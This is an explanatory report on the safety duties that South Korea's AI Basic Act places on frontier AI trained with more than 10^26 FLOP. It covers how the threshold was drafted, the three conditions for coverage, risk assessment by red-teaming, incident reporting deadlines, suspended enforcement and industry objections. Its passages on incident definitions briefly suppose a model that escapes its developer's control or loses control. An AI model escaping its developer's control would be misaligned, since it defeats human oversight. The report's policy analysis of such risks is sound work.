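# South Korea's safety obligations for frontier AI above a compute threshold

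## How a compute threshold entered Korean law, 2024 to 2025

Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act places safety duties on companies that develop or offer the AI systems trained with the most compute. The Act, formally the Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust, is the country's general AI statute and has been in force since 22 January 2026. Under Article 32, a company must identify, assess and reduce the risks of such a system throughout its life cycle, monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT), which writes and enforces the rules. These companies are "AI business operators" under the Act. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, the term covers both developers and businesses that build products or services on someone else's AI. The first criterion for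 whether Article 32 applies to a system is a threshold of 10^26 operations of cumulative training compute.

### What the threshold counts

Developers train a language model by running it over a huge body of text, cut into word fragments called tokens, and repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside the model that determine its output. All of this is arithmetic. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one step of it, such as a single multiplication, and cumulative training compute is the total number of steps over all the training stages that the rules count. Engineers estimate it with a rule of thumb:

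training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the number of operations that training requires per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes two, because the computer multiplies by the parameter once and adds the result once. Working out how to correct the parameter takes about four more. A model with one trillion parameters (10^12) and 17 trillion training tokens (1.7 × 10^13) therefore needs about 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP, just over the Korean threshold. With 16 trillion tokens, the same model would stay just under it.

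This is only an estimate. For models that use a fraction of their parameters on each token, engineers count only that fraction. MSIT's September 2025 draft guidelines allowed several methods. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* lists theoretical estimation, statistical methods and hardware logs.

The Korean threshold is a total number of operations, but English accounts often give it as a speed. *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* (Min, 2025) and *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Seungmin Helen Lee, 2026) both put it at 10^26 operations per second. Even the English version of the Ministry of Science and ICT's press release of 12 November 2025, *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), has "per second" in its main text, though its attachment gives a total. The two are easy to confuse because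 "FLOPs" is the plural of a count and "FLOPS" is the usual abbreviation for a speed. A computing cluster that performs 10^18 operations per second, far below the misreported speed, would still reach a total of 10^26 in about three years.

### Four layers of rules, and two kinds of regulated AI

Korean AI rules have four layers: the Act, an enforcement decree, notices and guidelines. The National Assembly passes the Act, a presidential enforcement decree fills in what the Act leaves open, and ministry notices set out how to comply in practice, for instance what to document and when to file it. Companies must obey all three. The guidelines contain methods, examples and forms. They are not binding, although Baker Botts notes that MSIT intends them to shape implementation. A notice on safety gets its force from Article 32(3) of the Act, which delegates the methods of compliance to it, according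 to *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안* (2026), a submission by the Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI.

Who can change a condition, and how easily, depends on whether it is in the Act, a decree, a notice or guidelines. Only the Assembly can amend the Act. A decree must go through public comment, regulatory review and a check by the Ministry of Government Legislation. MSIT can rewrite a notice on its own authority, and guidelines even more easily. Much of the drafting history of Article 32 concerns which of these texts each condition went into.

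The Act also regulates "high-impact AI", which is easily confused with the "high-performance AI" that falls under Article 32. Training compute is the starting point for identifying high-performance AI. High-impact AI is instead defined by its use, and Articles 33 to 35 cover it separately. CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), defines it as AI that may significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights in one of a list of fields, including energy, drinking water, medical devices, hiring, loan assessments and the grading of schoolchildren.

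A small program that screens loan applicants can be high-impact AI even if it needed very little training. A very large general-purpose model can be high-performance AI without being used in any of the listed fields. A system can also be both, as Lee points out in the Stimson Center paper, and its operator then has two sets of duties.

### An Act without a number

The Assembly passed the Act on 26 December 2024. It merged 19 bills, according to the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). MLex, a regulatory news service, later described the process as rushed and carried out amid severe political deadlock. The Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) opened its announcement with a summary that listed new institutions, support for industry, and a foundation of trust for high-impact and generative AI, but did not mention AI trained with large amounts of compute.

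Article 32 covered AI systems whose cumulative training compute reached a certain threshold. The Assembly left that threshold to be set by presidential decree.

Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology announced Enforcement Decree* reports that MSIT announced on 15 January 2025 that it was drafting an enforcement decree. MSIT planned to publish a draft by the end of June but released the first version on 8 September. Two draft notices and five draft guidelines followed on 17 September. By then, industry and civil society groups had been lobbying for months. Days after the vote on the AI Basic Act, an institute of the Korean internet companies' association had published a paper on the "paradox" of a promotion law that blocks industry, according to Asia Business Daily's *Concerns Over AI Basic Act's Ambiguous Regulations Hindering Industry Development*.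 In April, civil society groups had asked MSIT for a wider definition of high-impact AI and more safeguards, according to MLex's *Enhance safeguards in AI law decrees, South Korea civil society groups demand* (2025).

### Where 10^26 came from

The September draft already set the threshold at 10^26 operations, the figure used in President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023. That order required companies to report to the US government on models trained with more compute than this, including the results of their safety tests. The figure was to apply until the Department of Commerce set its own technical conditions, but the department had not done so when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, one day before South Korea promulgated the AI Basic Act. Korean observers knew of the revocation well before MSIT published a draft. *AI 기본법에 따른 혁신과 규제 사이의 방향* (전, 2025), a report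 of March 2025 on the Act, lists the revocation among the recent developments that Korea had to weigh.

In its November 2025 press release, the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) explained its choice of threshold by citing advances in AI technology and the direction of regulation abroad, giving an American standard of 10^26 as an example. The attachment names two foreign laws: the EU's AI Act, with a threshold of 10^25, and California's frontier AI transparency act, with a threshold of 10^26. The American standard must have been California's, because the federal one no longer existed by then.

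California's governor signed that act on 29 September, three weeks after the first Korean draft appeared, so the act supported a figure that MSIT had already chosen. The figure more likely came from Biden's order, or from the Californian bill while it was still pending, though MSIT has not said this explicitly. MSIT justified 10^26 essentially on the grounds that others used it. The release contains no estimate of how many systems would exceed the threshold and no argument that a particular danger begins there.

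### The drafts of September and November

The September package added two conditions to the 10^26 compute threshold. The system also had to incorporate state-of-the-art AI technology and be capable of broad and material effects on human life, safety and fundamental rights. Bae, Kim & Lee's *Publication of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines Under the Framework Act* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists both conditions beside the threshold. The draft wording that BSA quoted in its submissions requires them in addition to the compute figure, so Baker Botts appear to have misread the rule when they at one point treat the risk criteria as an alternative way for systems below the threshold to fall under the regime.

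Article 23 of the draft decree set the 10^26 compute threshold, while the draft safety notice set the other two conditions. In the English version by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a US trade group (CCIA, 2025), Article 23 covered systems that reached the threshold and also met standards that the minister would publish in view of technical progress and the level of risk. MSIT could therefore have used its notice to exempt systems from Article 32, but not to bring in systems below 10^26.

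CCIA wanted all three conditions in the decree for legal certainty. Article 23 of the November draft kept only the compute figure and the reference to further risk factors. BSA's December comments on the draft, *「인공지능 발전과 신뢰 기반 조성 등에 관한 기본법」 시행령(안)* (2025), still cited Article 3(2) of the draft notice for the other two conditions.

Almost nothing changed for high-performance AI between September and November. The amendment that upset BSA concerned the labelling of AI-generated content. Under the September draft, companies could choose between a label that people can read and one that only machines can read. The November draft required at least one notice to the user alongside a machine-readable label. MSIT also set the grace period for fines at a minimum of one year, after leaving its length open in the September papers.

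The draft safety notice also set a reporting schedule. According to Baker Botts, companies would file a first report three months after a system's status was confirmed and then report annually, with extra reports within one month of a material change or a new risk and within seven days of a serious incident. In October, BSA's *「인공지능 발전과 신뢰 기반 조성 등에 관한 기본법」 하위법령 및 가이드라인(안)* (2025) argued that constant filing would draw effort away from managing risks. It proposed that companies keep their safety documents and hand them over only when MSIT investigated actual harm. That would have defeated most of the purpose of a reporting duty, because MSIT would have learned of a risk only after it had caused harm.

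### The consultation

The formal consultation on the decree ran from 12 November to 22 December 2025. Civil society groups complained that the rules would cover almost nothing. Sangeun Lee (2025), in *S. Korea*, a report from the newspaper Hankyung, has them calling the regulation "virtually non-existent", for reasons that concern high-impact AI and penalties:

- MSIT had added no new fields to the Act's list, and its criteria left out most surveillance technology. One example was the robot dogs that Hyundai Steel had deployed at a plant, which critics saw as a way to monitor workers.
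- Hospitals, employers and banks that use AI to diagnose, hire or lend counted as mere "users" and had no duty to explain anything.
- Fines would not start for at least a year.

None of these complaints concerned the compute threshold. Min, a privacy lawyer, had criticized it as too high in response to the September draft, writing that a threshold ten times the European one would cover very few models. That objection weakens over time, because a fixed threshold covers more models as training runs use more compute.

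Industry groups asked for a delay. BSA wanted MSIT to suspend Articles 31 to 36, the whole block of duties on companies. It argued that a grace period on fines would leave those duties in force, so MSIT could still demand documents, inspect offices and issue corrective orders, all of which bring costs and damage reputations. It also objected that companies would have less than a month between the end of the consultation and the start of the law. CCIA asked for a moratorium on enforcement of at least six months, preferably a year, citing some 400 pages of draft guidelines.

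CCIA conceded that Article 32's requirements were "themselves not onerous" and matched what companies already did voluntarily, but both CCIA and BSA objected to their scope. They wanted the duties to apply to the underlying model rather than to each system built on it, because one language model can be used in hundreds of products and each might otherwise need its own risk assessment. CCIA also wanted an exemption for fine-tuned versions of a covered model. BSA asked for a procedure by which a company could show that its model posed no serious risk.

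Both also urged MSIT to drop compute as a trigger, but MSIT could hardly have done so by decree because the Act itself makes compute the test. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), a report by a Washington think tank, addressed the same objection to the National Assembly, which could amend the Act. BSA also confused the Act's two categories when it objected that a compute rule presumes every heavily trained model to be high-impact AI. The Act makes no such presumption.

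MSIT responded on 24 December, two days after the consultation closed. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reported that the ministry would finalise the decree largely as drafted, had rejected calls to suspend obligations, and had promised flexible enforcement with a temporary suspension of fines. Since September, the ministry had maintained that a grace period on fines would have practically the same effect as suspending the rules. It also presented the decree as a minimum, written to promote the industry more than to regulate it, and offered companies a support centre and help with costs. The ministry could not suspend the obligations itself, because the Act sets the duties and their starting date. At least one lawmaker had proposed delaying the start until January 2029, but the Assembly did not change the date.

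The government promulgated the decree on 21 January 2026, one day before it took effect. The final text largely followed the draft, with one exception that matters for Article 32. According to BSA's description, the decree itself now contained all three conditions, as CCIA had wanted, so MSIT could no longer change any of them by notice alone.

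## The rules in force since January 2026

The test for high-performance AI is in Article 24 of the enforcement decree, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 시행과 그 시사점* (2026), a law firm's note to clients. Article 32 of the Act applies to a system only if all three of these conditions hold:

- Its cumulative training compute is at least 10^26 FLOP.
- It uses the most advanced AI technology.
- It risks a broad and serious effect on human life, physical safety and fundamental rights.

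Shin & Kim and the US International Trade Administration shorten the last condition to fundamental rights alone, while BSA quotes the longer wording. The difference probably matters little, because the fundamental rights in the Korean constitution are already very wide-ranging. BSA counts equality, choice of occupation, privacy, free expression and property among them. Almost any widely used AI affects some of these, so the condition's scope depends mostly on what counts as "broad and serious".

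### A model above the threshold can still be exempt

Article 32 applies only to systems that meet every condition, so a developer can train a model well past 10^26 FLOP and still have no obligations under it. For example, a company might use 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train a model that only forecasts the weather. The model may be the most advanced of its kind, but if it poses no serious risk to anyone, Article 32 does not apply.

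A chatbot trained with the same compute could be exempt for a different reason. "Most advanced" is a relative term, so a model that met the test at its release might stop meeting it two years later because newer models have overtaken it, even if it has just as many users and is just as dangerous. The fixed compute threshold covers more models over time, but the technology condition may exempt older ones.

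A model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP is outside Article 32, however capable or dangerous it is, because the decree requires a model to meet all its conditions, including the compute threshold. If the decree had joined them with "or", MSIT could have applied the article to such a model because of its risks alone.

The narrow version is defensible because training compute is a crude measure of danger. During the consultation, BSA had asked for a way to show that a model trained with a lot of compute posed no serious risk. The risk condition lets companies argue this, but it does not provide the formal procedure BSA wanted.

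### Who decides

The developer seems to make the first decision about whether its AI meets the criteria. In *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, Eichen counts the deadline for submitting results from that decision. MSIT also runs a support desk that helps companies work out whether the Act covers their systems, according to Jie (2026) in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*.

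A company unsure whether its AI system is high-impact can formally ask MSIT to confirm its status under Article 33, though Eichen notes that the answer is administrative guidance and does not bind a court. The table of contents published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute shows no matching article for high-performance AI. If a developer concluded that its model was not "most advanced" and MSIT disagreed, the ministry would presumably have to investigate and order the company to comply.

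It is also unclear what either side would base its argument on. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology adopted guidelines* reports that the safety guidelines cover how to determine whether Article 32 applies. But Eichen, Shin & Kim, and BSA all repeat the phrases about advanced technology and serious effects without giving a criterion for either.

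MSIT's September 2025 draft guidelines on high-impact AI, which deal with very similar wording, provide the closest thing to a criterion. Bae, Kim & Lee report that the drafts assess risk by combining the likelihood and severity of harm. To decide whether the effect is serious, a company considers which right is at stake and how far the AI raises the risk above the existing baseline. Under this approach, the developer of a large language model would ask how much the model adds to existing dangers, such as those from search engines or older models. However, MSIT wrote the drafts for a different category and might not apply them here.

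### What a covered developer must do

MSIT released the safety guidelines on 22 January 2026, the day the Act took effect. Digital Policy Alert describes them as a reference document that the ministry may revise as the law, the technology or the risks change. The guidelines are interpretive and not legally binding. Eichen wrongly says the same of the decree.

Article 32's safety duties apply to AI business operators in general, and Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance* summarises the article as a duty on operators "using" heavily trained systems. The guidelines are narrower. According to Eichen, they place the duties on the developer that trained the AI, and a company that builds a service on that AI has them only if it substantially modifies the system.

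This partly addresses the complaint from CCIA and BSA about the scope of the duties. Outsourcing development does not by itself free a company from the duties, because the company may still count as the developer if it has enough control over the design.

The covered developer then needs a risk management programme for the AI's whole life cycle, limited to foreseeable risks. Bae, Kim & Lee reports that the September draft notice limited "risk" to technically foreseeable cases, and Digital Policy Alert describes the final guidelines as dealing with "reasonably foreseeable" risks. Eichen divides the programme into identifying, assessing and mitigating these risks.

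The developer identifies risks through research, past incidents and red-team testing, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The guidelines list systemic risks, errors, bias, security vulnerabilities and potential for misuse. The developer must document this work and update it every quarter.

If testers find that a new model will help a user write malicious software for a power plant's control system, the developer records the finding as a potential for misuse. A separate group then assesses how severe, material, likely, frequent and manageable the harm would be. That group must bring together several disciplines and be independent of the development, business and marketing teams.

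The developer next ranks the risk against the others by severity and likelihood and chooses a remedy, perhaps a filter that blocks such requests. The guidelines call for a structured approval process that is more demanding for greater risks, so this one would need higher-level approval than a minor error. After adding the filter, the developer must repeat the assessment to check that it works. The programme produces a record of each risk, its rating, the approved remedy and the result of the second assessment.

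All of these assessors can work for the developer, so they need only be independent within the company. Eichen mentions no requirement for an outside evaluation before release. By contrast, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in 2026 that AI undergo outside evaluation and safety checks whenever it reaches certain levels of capability. In September, 윤 (2026) compared the two approaches in *불 붙는 美 'AI 개발 감속론'…韓 'AI기본법' 다시 보니* and found that they share a concern but use different methods. A Korean developer can satisfy the guidelines with its own staff's judgement if it documents that judgement and sends the results to MSIT.

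### Incidents and filing

A covered developer must also prepare for failures after release. In Eichen's summary of the rules, a safety incident is an event that seriously affects people's lives, safety or fundamental rights, or public safety. It could be a leak of personal data, illegal or harmful output, a serious malfunction, a loss of control over the system, or physical or social harm caused by the AI's output.

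The developer must have written criteria for what counts as an incident and monitor continuously for incidents and early warning signs. It must appoint a dedicated response team that is independent of the developer's business interests and can call on outside experts. It must also have a procedure for each stage, from recognising an incident to reviewing it afterwards, and train everyone involved in the system's life cycle to follow these procedures. The developer reports an incident to MSIT within 24 hours of learning of it and sends further reports within days. The draft notice of August 2026 would make this timetable binding.

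Separately from these incident reports, the developer must submit documents on its risk management programme and incident response system within three months of determining that its AI is covered. It must file again within one month if a modification raises the risk or the developer discovers new risks. Eichen's account of the final rules does not mention the annual report that Baker Botts found in the September draft notice.

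These deadlines had a weak legal basis in January. The Act requires companies to submit results, but MSIT had not yet issued the notice that is to set out how. A developer that filed after four months would have departed from the guidelines but probably would not have broken the law.

Filings and incident reports go to MSIT. Article 12 of the Act also provides for a Korean AI Safety Institute, whose job Jie describes as overseeing assessments of safety and trust. Neither Eichen nor Digital Policy Alert mentions a role for the institute in the guidelines. MSIT might well ask it to examine a filing, since judging a developer's red-team results takes technical expertise, but the procedure does not appear to require this.

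### Investigations, orders and fines

MSIT can request data and carry out inspections under Article 40, and if it finds a breach of Article 32, it can issue a corrective order. If the company defies that order, MSIT can fine it up to 30 million won (about $20,300), but it cannot fine the company for the breach itself. A developer that had never assessed its model's risks could therefore avoid a fine by complying once it received the order.

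Jie describes this sequence as applying to the whole Act, but some breaches lead to a fine without any prior order. Bae, Kim & Lee list two in Article 43(1): failing to tell users in advance that a service uses generative or high-impact AI, and failing to appoint a domestic representative. Failing to assess a frontier model's risks leads to a fine only after an order.

The fine is also tiny for large developers. One with annual revenue of one trillion won (roughly $680 million) would pay at most 0.003% of that revenue. Companies face no criminal penalties either, according to Jie. Any real pressure would have to come from the corrective order and the resulting bad publicity.

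Enforcement is mostly on hold. In December, MSIT had promised to suspend only fines. Shin & Kim report that its January policy suspended investigations, corrective orders and fines for at least a year, until 22 January 2027 at the earliest. Officials told Jie that MSIT may extend the period depending on international standards and market conditions.

During the suspension, MSIT may investigate only in extremely rare cases where an AI causes a serious social problem, such as a fatal accident or a violation of human rights. Eichen warns companies that the ministry keeps its authority to issue corrective orders throughout the year. This is compatible with Shin & Kim's account, because the suspension is a ministry policy and doesn't change the ministry's legal powers. The duties also remain in force.

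The suspension defeats much of the purpose of Article 32, which is to make companies find dangers before anyone gets hurt. For at least a year, MSIT will generally check on companies only after serious harm. BSA had proposed a similar approach in October 2025. Companies are still legally required to file, but MSIT does not plan to enforce that requirement for now.

### Foreign developers

Most companies that train models at this scale are outside Korea. The Act covers them if their AI may affect users in Korea, whether or not they have an office there. A foreign developer that meets the three conditions therefore has the same duties as a Korean one.

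To give itself a point of contact, MSIT can require some of these companies to have a domestic representative, a person or firm with an address or office in Korea. Article 36 of the Act and Article 29 of the decree apply to a company with no Korean address or office of its own if any of the following is true:

- Its total revenue in the previous year was at least one trillion won.
- Its revenue from AI services in the previous year was at least 10 billion won (about $6.8 million).
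- It averaged at least one million Korean users a day over the last three months of the previous year.
- MSIT has fined it for defying a corrective order.

Eichen gives only the three size thresholds. Shin & Kim add a fourth case, which covers a smaller company that has already ignored MSIT once.

The representative submits the results of the developer's safety measures under Article 32. It also handles requests to confirm whether an AI is high-impact and helps carry out the duties that follow if it is. Shin & Kim's list of tasks does not include incident reports, so a developer abroad may have to meet the 24-hour deadline itself.

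Any company that can afford a training run of 10^26 FLOP and sells its model widely in Korea would probably exceed at least one of the size thresholds. A foreign developer below all of them would still have to comply with Article 32, but MSIT would have nobody in the country to send an order to. Failing to appoint a representative carries the same maximum fine of 30 million won, which is also suspended.

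### Which models are covered

When the Act took effect, the government believed that no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the test. Jie reported this on 22 January 2026, two days after Kim Kyeong-man, the deputy minister in charge of AI policy, briefed journalists in Seoul. Officials presented the safety duties for frontier AI as the first in the world to be written into law. This was odd, because two months earlier the ministry had justified its threshold by citing laws in the EU and California.

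In Jie's report, the government did not explain which condition the largest models failed to meet. Independent estimates suggest that some had already passed 10^26 FLOP by then, and the leading American models of January 2026 could hardly have failed the technology condition. The two remaining possibilities are that MSIT doubted the compute estimates, since developers seldom publish their totals, or that it set a very high bar for "broad and serious" effects.

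If the doubt was about compute, larger training runs would eventually resolve it and bring models under Article 32. But if the obstacle was the risk condition, a model could far exceed the compute threshold and remain exempt until MSIT changed its assessment of the risk.

The government said that no service in Korea yet counted as high-impact AI either, although it expected that highly automated cars might in future.

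No company is publicly known to have submitted results under Article 32. On the government's reading in January, none had anything to submit.

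## The draft notice of July 2026 and the review of the law

MSIT released a draft of the missing safety notice for comment in July 2026, and BSA responded on 24 August. The ministry had not issued a final version by 29 October, according to the Busan Ilbo report *사내용 AI까지 규제?…한경협, AI기본법 19건 손질 건의* (박동해, 2026), and it appears not to have issued one since. *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로* (김동원, 2026), an overview from 14 November, still describes the Korean duties using only the Act and the decree. MSIT also does not seem to have announced a revised draft or a deferral.

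Until the notice is final, companies have only the non-binding January guidelines. The notice would make its requirements legally binding, so MSIT could, for example, issue a corrective order over a late incident report. It would not add a new penalty and would have little immediate effect while MSIT's suspension of enforcement lasts.

The most detailed public account of the draft is *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026) by BSA, a critic of the draft. It quotes or summarises the draft's definitions, rule for counting compute and deadlines for reporting incidents. It does not discuss the three-month deadline for filing safety results, so it is unclear whether the draft would make that binding too.

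### How the draft counts compute

Article 3(2) of the draft counts "any training-related computation, including data pre-processing and fine-tuning". Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model, usually on a much smaller and more specialised dataset. A developer must therefore keep counting after the main training run ends, and the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token gives only part of the total.

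As an exception, developers may leave out computation that did not substantially contribute to actually improving the AI's capabilities. A run that crashed and produced nothing usable would presumably qualify. Small trial runs are harder to classify, because the developer discards those models but uses the results to choose better settings for the final one.

Reinforcement learning raises a similar problem. In this kind of training, a model makes many attempts at a task, and the developer adjusts it to favour the successful ones. Generating the attempts can take a large share of the compute. That compute is clearly related to training, but a developer close to the threshold could argue that the discarded attempts contributed nothing.

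The January guidelines may count operations differently from the draft notice. Their September 2025 draft offered several methods for measuring operations, but such methods do not determine which operations to include. BSA complains that the draft notice does not explain how it relates to the guidelines. If the two conflicted, the notice would prevail because it is binding.

### When a second company crosses the threshold

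Like the January guidelines, the draft places the Article 32 duties on the developer of a covered AI and on any AI business operator that brings an AI under the article through a "substantial modification". Suppose that company A trains a base model with 9.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and company B fine-tunes it with another 1 × 10^25:

9.2 × 10^25 + 1.0 × 10^25 = 1.02 × 10^26

Company A has no duties under Article 32 because its model is below the threshold, but B's version is above it. If that version also meets the technology and risk conditions, and B's work counts as a substantial modification, B has all the duties for a model to which it contributed about a tenth of the training. If B could show that 3 × 10^24 FLOP of its fine-tuning achieved nothing, the total would fall to 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP, below the threshold, and neither company would have any duties under the article.

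B also needs to know how much compute A used. If A has not published the figure, B might have to estimate it from the sizes of the model and its training data. An error of a few per cent would change the answer here.

Few companies fine-tune on this scale. If the base model has a trillion parameters, 1 × 10^25 FLOP would train it on about 1.7 trillion more tokens. A cluster performing 10^18 operations per second would need almost four months to do this. Adapting the same model to a company's own documents, with perhaps 100 million tokens, takes about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of the threshold. Ordinary fine-tuning would therefore take a model over the threshold only if the model was already extremely close to it.

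A company could also bring a model under Article 32 with very little compute by changing what the model does. For example, an electricity company could take a weather model that is above the threshold but exempt, and adapt it to decide when to cut power to whole districts. The new version might meet the risk condition, and the company would then owe the duties. An ordinary business seems more likely to become responsible this way than through the arithmetic above.

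### Incidents and deadlines

The draft defines a risk as the likelihood that AI will infringe someone's life, body or fundamental rights, together with the severity of the potential harm. The Korean version of BSA's submission has slightly fuller wording that covers the AI's whole life cycle and refers to the "safety" of life and body.

The draft defines an "AI-related safety incident" as a case in which a malfunction or similar cause leads to either a risk materialising or serious harm to public safety. Here "serious" applies only to public safety. In Eichen's summary of the January rules, it also applied to effects on individuals, so the draft may have lowered the threshold for reporting.

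The reference to a malfunction might also narrow the definition. If a user persuades a chatbot to write malicious software, the chatbot's safeguards have failed, and a developer could reasonably call that a malfunction. But if the user gets the same help through a series of innocent-looking requests, the chatbot may have worked as designed. It is unclear whether the phrase "or a similar cause" covers this second case.

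Article 8(3) requires three reports to MSIT:

- The company reports that an incident has occurred within 24 hours of becoming aware of it.
- It reports its initial response within seven days of the first report.
- It reports the outcome within 15 days of the first report, including the cause, the scale of the harm, the follow-up measures and a plan to prevent a recurrence.

A developer that learns of an incident at 9 a.m. on 1 March must file its first report by 9 a.m. on 2 March. If it files on 2 March, the second report is due by 9 March and the last by 17 March. The first deadline matches the one in the January guidelines and is shorter than the seven days in the September 2025 draft.

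### BSA's objections

BSA's first complaint about the wording is that the draft does not define "substantial modification" or "substantial contribution". It argues that businesses routinely fine-tune models and need to know when this would bring them under Article 32. The terms need definitions, but the risk to ordinary businesses is smaller than BSA suggests, because routine fine-tuning adds little compute. BSA also overstates the rule's scope when it writes that any AI above 10^26 FLOP is covered. The rule applies only if all three conditions hold, as BSA correctly says elsewhere in the same submission.

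MSIT could solve much of the problem with a numerical rule, for instance by treating fine-tuning as substantial only if it uses more than a set share of the original training compute. It would need a separate test for cases like the weather model, where the change in use matters more than the amount of training.

BSA repeats its request that the duties apply to models and not to the systems built on them, such as translation apps. It is right that a compute threshold fits models better, because the compute is used to train the model, not to build the rest of the app. But the risk condition fits systems better, because the same model is more dangerous when it can run programs on a company's network than when it can only answer questions. A developer could assess the model once and then add a shorter assessment for each product that gives it new powers, but BSA does not propose this.

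BSA's objection to the duties of companies that modify models is stronger. Fine-tuning someone else's model does not give a company access to the model's training data, architecture or earlier safety test results. Yet Article 32 requires the company to deal with risks over the model's whole life cycle, including stages in which it took no part. In the example above, B would have to document A's work, while A would have no duties. BSA wants to limit B's duties to the risks that B's modification creates.

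That would be fairer to B, but A would still be below the threshold, so nobody would have to assess the dangers already present in the base model. B can also do more than BSA implies, because a company able to use 1 × 10^25 FLOP for fine-tuning can afford to red-team the finished model, and it can do this without seeing the training data. It would be better to make B responsible for testing the finished model and require A to share what it knows.

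The Federation of Korean Industries (FKI), which represents large Korean companies, has asked for something similar for high-impact AI. 박동해 reports that the FKI wants developers to be required to pass on information about risk management, because under the current rules they are only asked to make an effort to do so. The FKI also accepts that a company that turns a general business tool into high-impact AI should be responsible for managing the risks.

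BSA also says that the draft confuses developers with companies that use their models. The Act distinguishes the two. A February 2026 newsletter from Shin & Kim gives Naver and OpenAI as examples of developers, and Wrtn Technologies, which offers a writing service built on AI models, as an example of a company using AI. Under the draft, a company like Wrtn would have no Article 32 duties unless it substantially modified a model and thereby brought that model under the article. The confusion BSA describes is therefore limited to companies that make such modifications.

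### Would companies know what to report?

BSA argues that the draft defines incidents too vaguely for a company to tell a reportable event from a minor error. It asks whether harm to a person's "body" has to be physical. The Korean wording about physical safety suggests so, but sets no minimum severity. The reference to fundamental rights is even broader. An AI that wrongly rejects one job applicant may have infringed a right, and the draft doesn't make clear whether that counts as a reportable incident.

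BSA would limit reports to specified harms such as death, serious physical injury or major property damage. This is clearer, but it might exclude a leak of millions of people's medical records. It would also exclude a model that escaped its developer's control without hurting anyone, and MSIT would learn a lot from a report of such an escape. MSIT could instead keep rights and loss of control in the definition and add a minimum severity or number of people affected.

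BSA also warns that companies might assess fewer risks to have fewer incidents to report. This argument is weak because the draft defines an incident using its own general definition of risk, not the risks a company has listed. A shorter list would therefore not remove the duty to report.

The unclear start of the 24-hour period is a more serious problem. A company might suspect an incident on Monday, think it likely on Wednesday and confirm it on Friday, and the draft does not specify which of these counts as becoming aware. BSA wants the period to start on confirmation. That would give companies a reason to investigate slowly, so it would probably be better to start the period when a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred.

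BSA also worries that a developer could be liable for an incident that only its customer knew about. The draft offers some protection, since the reporting period starts with awareness of the incident. But BSA says the draft does not settle who must report, and a customer that notices an incident may have no duty to tell the developer, so the incident could go unreported.

### Are the deadlines too short?

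BSA considers the first deadline (24 hours) and the last (15 days) too short, and points out that the EU and California usually allow longer for a first report. Twenty-four hours is probably workable if MSIT accepts a brief notice that something has happened. The 15-day deadline is harder to meet, because by then the company must have found the cause, measured the harm, removed the remaining risk and planned how to prevent a recurrence. Finding out why a large model behaved as it did may take months.

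BSA proposes instead that companies submit a final report "as soon as practicable", which would let them postpone it almost indefinitely. MSIT could keep the 15-day deadline for a provisional report and require updates until the investigation ends. BSA's request to let companies use their existing procedures for cybersecurity incidents is easier to accept, as long as those procedures also cover failures that involve no attack.

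Above all, BSA wants MSIT to defer the whole notice until the ministry has finished reviewing the Act. Otherwise, it argues, companies will build procedures that they soon have to rebuild. FKI, by contrast, urged MSIT in October to finalise the notice soon, because companies do not know what to prepare.

FKI has the better case on this point. The duties have been in force since January and would still apply if the notice were deferred, but companies would have no binding instructions on how to meet them. Much of the preparation, such as red-team testing and setting up an incident response team, would be useful under almost any revised rule. MSIT has not publicly answered BSA's submission, and civil society groups do not seem to have published comments on this draft.

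### The working group on improving the Act

BSA wants MSIT to wait for a review that began in March 2026, when the ministry launched the AI Basic Act Improvement Working Group. The group's members come from universities, industry associations and civil society, and BSA takes part. MSIT explained that the earlier consultations had produced a wide range of opinions, some of which required more discussion or changes to the Act and the decree.

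BSA expects the group to consider whether cumulative compute is still an appropriate criterion for the duties in Article 32, whether those duties should apply to models or systems, and which companies should bear them. These are also BSA's main complaints, so it may give them more weight in its account than other members would.

Dropping compute as a criterion would require a vote in the National Assembly, while the notice could clarify how the duties apply to companies that modify models, within the limits of the Act. The group appears to have published no conclusions on Article 32 by early December.

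FKI sent MSIT 19 proposals in October. In the first, FKI says the Act does not make clear whether a company that builds AI for its own staff is an AI business operator, and it wants MSIT to treat internal AI separately unless it is high-impact AI. This is reasonable for an office assistant, but a broadly worded exemption could also release a developer from Article 32 while it uses a model above 10^26 FLOP only internally, even if the model is writing the company's software or running its experiments.

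Most companies have other worries about the Act. According to *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'* (조벼리, 2026), 212 of the 461 online queries that MSIT's support desk had received by September concerned transparency duties such as labelling AI-generated content. Article 32 affects far fewer companies, which may be one reason its notice has taken so long.

### A bill to let the state designate models

On 3 August, Kim Sung-won of the opposition People Power Party and other lawmakers introduced a bill that would let the state designate and manage AI models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, reports that they argue powerful models are creating new threats, while the Act has only general provisions on high-impact AI and no adequate system for managing high-risk models or responding to cyber threats.

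This leaves out Article 32, which already covers models trained with compute above the threshold. But the bill would also let the state designate a dangerous model below the threshold, and officials would make the first decision instead of the developer.

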